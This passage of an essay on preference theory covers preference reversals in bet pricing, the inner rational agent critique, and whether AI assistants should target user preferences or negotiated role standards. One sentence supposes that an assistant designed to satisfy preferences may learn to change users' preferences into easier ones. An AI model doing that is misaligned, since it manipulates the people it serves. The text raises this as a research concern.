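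Now suppose that somebody jogs her arm, so that she picks up the tea by accident. If one choice caused the next, this should make her more likely to pick tea tomorrow. But she will presumably go back to coffee, because the accident has not changed whatever inclines her towards it. A behaviourist who objects that a jogged arm is not a choice would have to explain what makes a movement a choice, and the obvious answer is that the person intended it.

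Feelings can also distinguish people who make the same choices. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money to the neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and is sorry that there will be no fair, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. Tony's regret suggests, before anyone has seen him give, that he would give if his neighbours did. A behaviourist can use regret as Clarke uses the skin response, as a sign that happens to predict choices, but a mentalist can also explain why it predicts them.

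This makes the mentalist account more convincing for anyone who wants to explain behaviour or predict it in new conditions, but it does not make preferences a measure of welfare. A voter can prefer that one party win the Senate while knowing that the result will never affect her. Preferences in Hausman's sense are total evaluations, so they include fear and duty as well as taste. A diner who orders soup to avoid being teased for ordering salad prefers, in this sense, soup to salad with teasing.

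*A New Definition of and Role for Preferences in Positive Economics* (2017) instead defines preferences as "overall" evaluations, which are only one of several influences on what people do. Someone can then choose against their preference out of duty or because a norm requires it. This definition is closer to underlying utility, but it leaves the observer with more influences to separate from preference. A man who visits his aunt every Sunday may enjoy her company or may go only because he promised, and on this definition he prefers to go only in the first case.

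### Preferences that form when someone asks

Both accounts run into trouble if people's rankings depend on the question. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people chose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they had rejected. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted that this mattered for economics and repeated the experiment in 1979 with real money. One of their pairs was:

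| Bet | Chance of winning | Otherwise | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 35 in 36 to win $4 | Lose $1 | $3.86 |
| Riskier | 11 in 36 to win $16 | Lose $1.50 | $3.85 |

Participants chose between the bets in each pair and stated the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the safer bet 99 times, but in 69 of those cases they put a higher price on the riskier one. They chose the riskier bet 174 times, and in only 22 of those cases did they put a higher price on the safer one. If people had one ranking and made errors equally often in both tasks, the two kinds of reversal should have been about equally common.

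Psychologists usually explain this by what each question brings to mind. A price is an amount of money, so people asked to name one start from the $16 prize and adjust too little for the poor odds. When they choose, they focus more on the chance of winning, and they don't consult an existing ranking in either case.

Such reversals can cost people money. Suppose a woman prices the riskier bet at $5 and the safer one at $3.50, but prefers the safer bet when she has to choose. If she will buy or sell at her stated prices, a trader can sell her the riskier bet for $5, swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for $3.50. She then has no bet and is $1.50 poorer. In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reported that reversals became much rarer after people had made a few such trades. But the trades may have led people to settle on a ranking rather than uncovered one they already had.

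A behaviourist can describe the reversals without contradiction by saying that the woman prefers the safer bet when she chooses between them and the riskier one when she prices them. That predicts what she will do but doesn't help a friend decide which bet to give her. A mentalist can say that she forms a real evaluation each time, but then her earlier choice may not predict her next evaluation.

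Some preferences are stable. Hardly anyone would rank $4 above $400, however a researcher put the question. The two bets, however, were worth almost the same on average, and constructed answers are most likely to conflict when options are close in value, unfamiliar or hard to compare. Underlying utility may therefore be definite in some comparisons and not in others.

### The inner rational agent

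Many behavioural economists treat conflicting choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with better reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method treats a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that causes the errors. The economist's task is to recover what the agent inside wants. They see little reason to believe that such an agent exists.

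Suppose a diner takes whichever dish is at the front of the counter. He may know exactly how both dishes taste and how they will affect his health, and simply feel like eating the one he sees first. If so, he has not reasoned badly, and better reasoning would not necessarily give him a ranking that ignores the display. The usual explanation, that the display distracted him from his real preference, may therefore be wrong.

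Behavioural welfare economists have an answer for other cases. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) had already argued that, with some added assumptions, choices can reveal both what people prefer and how they fail to get it. Suppose that after five heads in a row, a gambler would rather win $9 if a fair coin lands tails than $10 if it lands heads. If we assume that he cares only about money, we can infer that he wrongly believes tails is more likely. We can correct that belief without finding a complete underlying ranking of his options. Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not require such a ranking either, since it leaves soup and salad unranked if the diner's choice between them depends on the display.

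This answer still allows a more modest kind of welfare economics, in which economists can correct mistakes of fact and rank options that people choose consistently, but cannot say which dish the diner at the counter really wants. In later work, Sugden proposes judging policies by the opportunities they give people, regardless of what those people want. The smart pantry's owner is a hard case for this proposal, because the owner wanted fewer Doritos within reach.

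### What an assistant could aim at

Suppose an AI assistant has to buy one of the two bets for the woman who chose the safer one but put a higher price on the riskier one. If preferences are patterns of choice, the assistant can predict her answer to each question but has no reason to act on one answer rather than the other. If it just does what a person would have done, it will also order Adam's saucepans. If preferences are states of mind, the assistant should look for her reasons and check whether she has misread the odds. If she forms the preference when asked, the way the assistant asks partly determines what she wants. It could show her that her answers conflict and let her choose, but how it explains the conflict might affect her choice.

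Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some conflicts have no resolution for an assistant to find. They describe someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and yet not value them equally. If the options were exactly equal, a small pay rise at home should make the person prefer to stay, but often it doesn't.

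A range of utilities can represent this, but no single utility function can, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Suppose the person gives freedom between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight and security the rest. On a scale of 0 to 10, staying scores 9 for freedom and 2 for security, and the pay rise lifts the security score to 2.5. Moving scores 2 for freedom and 9 for security.

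| Option | Freedom has 60% of the weight | Freedom has 40% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Stay with a small pay rise | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Move | 4.8 | 6.2 |

The pay rise makes staying better under both weightings, but with or without it, staying does not beat moving under both. The person's behaviour will not show this gap directly, because they have to live somewhere, and an observer who sees them stay may conclude that they value freedom more.

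Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward function can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. They think it is a poor target for an assistant that helps someone with many parts of life over many years. Preferences follow from a person's reasons and values, and an assistant that records only preferences may be unable to extend them to a new situation. Preferences also change, and an assistant designed to satisfy them may learn to change them into ones easier to satisfy.

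Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, which the people affected would negotiate. A good assistant, for example, would explain both countries to the would-be migrant without pretending to know which is better. They argue that developers already do something similar in reinforcement learning from human feedback, since they ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than whether they would enjoy it.

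In *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences*, the economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to doubt that such standards can replace preferences. He argues that consistent moral choices reveal moral preferences, and that we can treat inconsistent ones as consistent preferences plus error. People who negotiate a standard for assistants would then be bargaining over their own preferences about how assistants should behave. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot determine how to divide inconsistent choices into preferences and errors. Hanson's argument also doesn't explain why people hold a standard, which an assistant would need to know to apply it to a new case.

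His point about disagreement is harder to answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves call the standards "oft-contested", and even an agreed standard can serve people badly. In a 1961 survey, 90 per cent of the American doctors who responded preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. When researchers repeated the survey at another hospital in the late 1970s, 97 per cent preferred to tell them. An assistant trained on the earlier standard would have hidden the diagnosis from patients who wanted to know it.

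A role-based assistant still has to learn what each user wants, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. The standard may require it to respect a patient's wish not to hear a prognosis, but the assistant has to find out whether this patient has that wish. If the patient changes the subject whenever the prognosis comes up, the assistant must decide whether that reflects a settled wish, a moment of fear or a dislike of discussing it with a machine.
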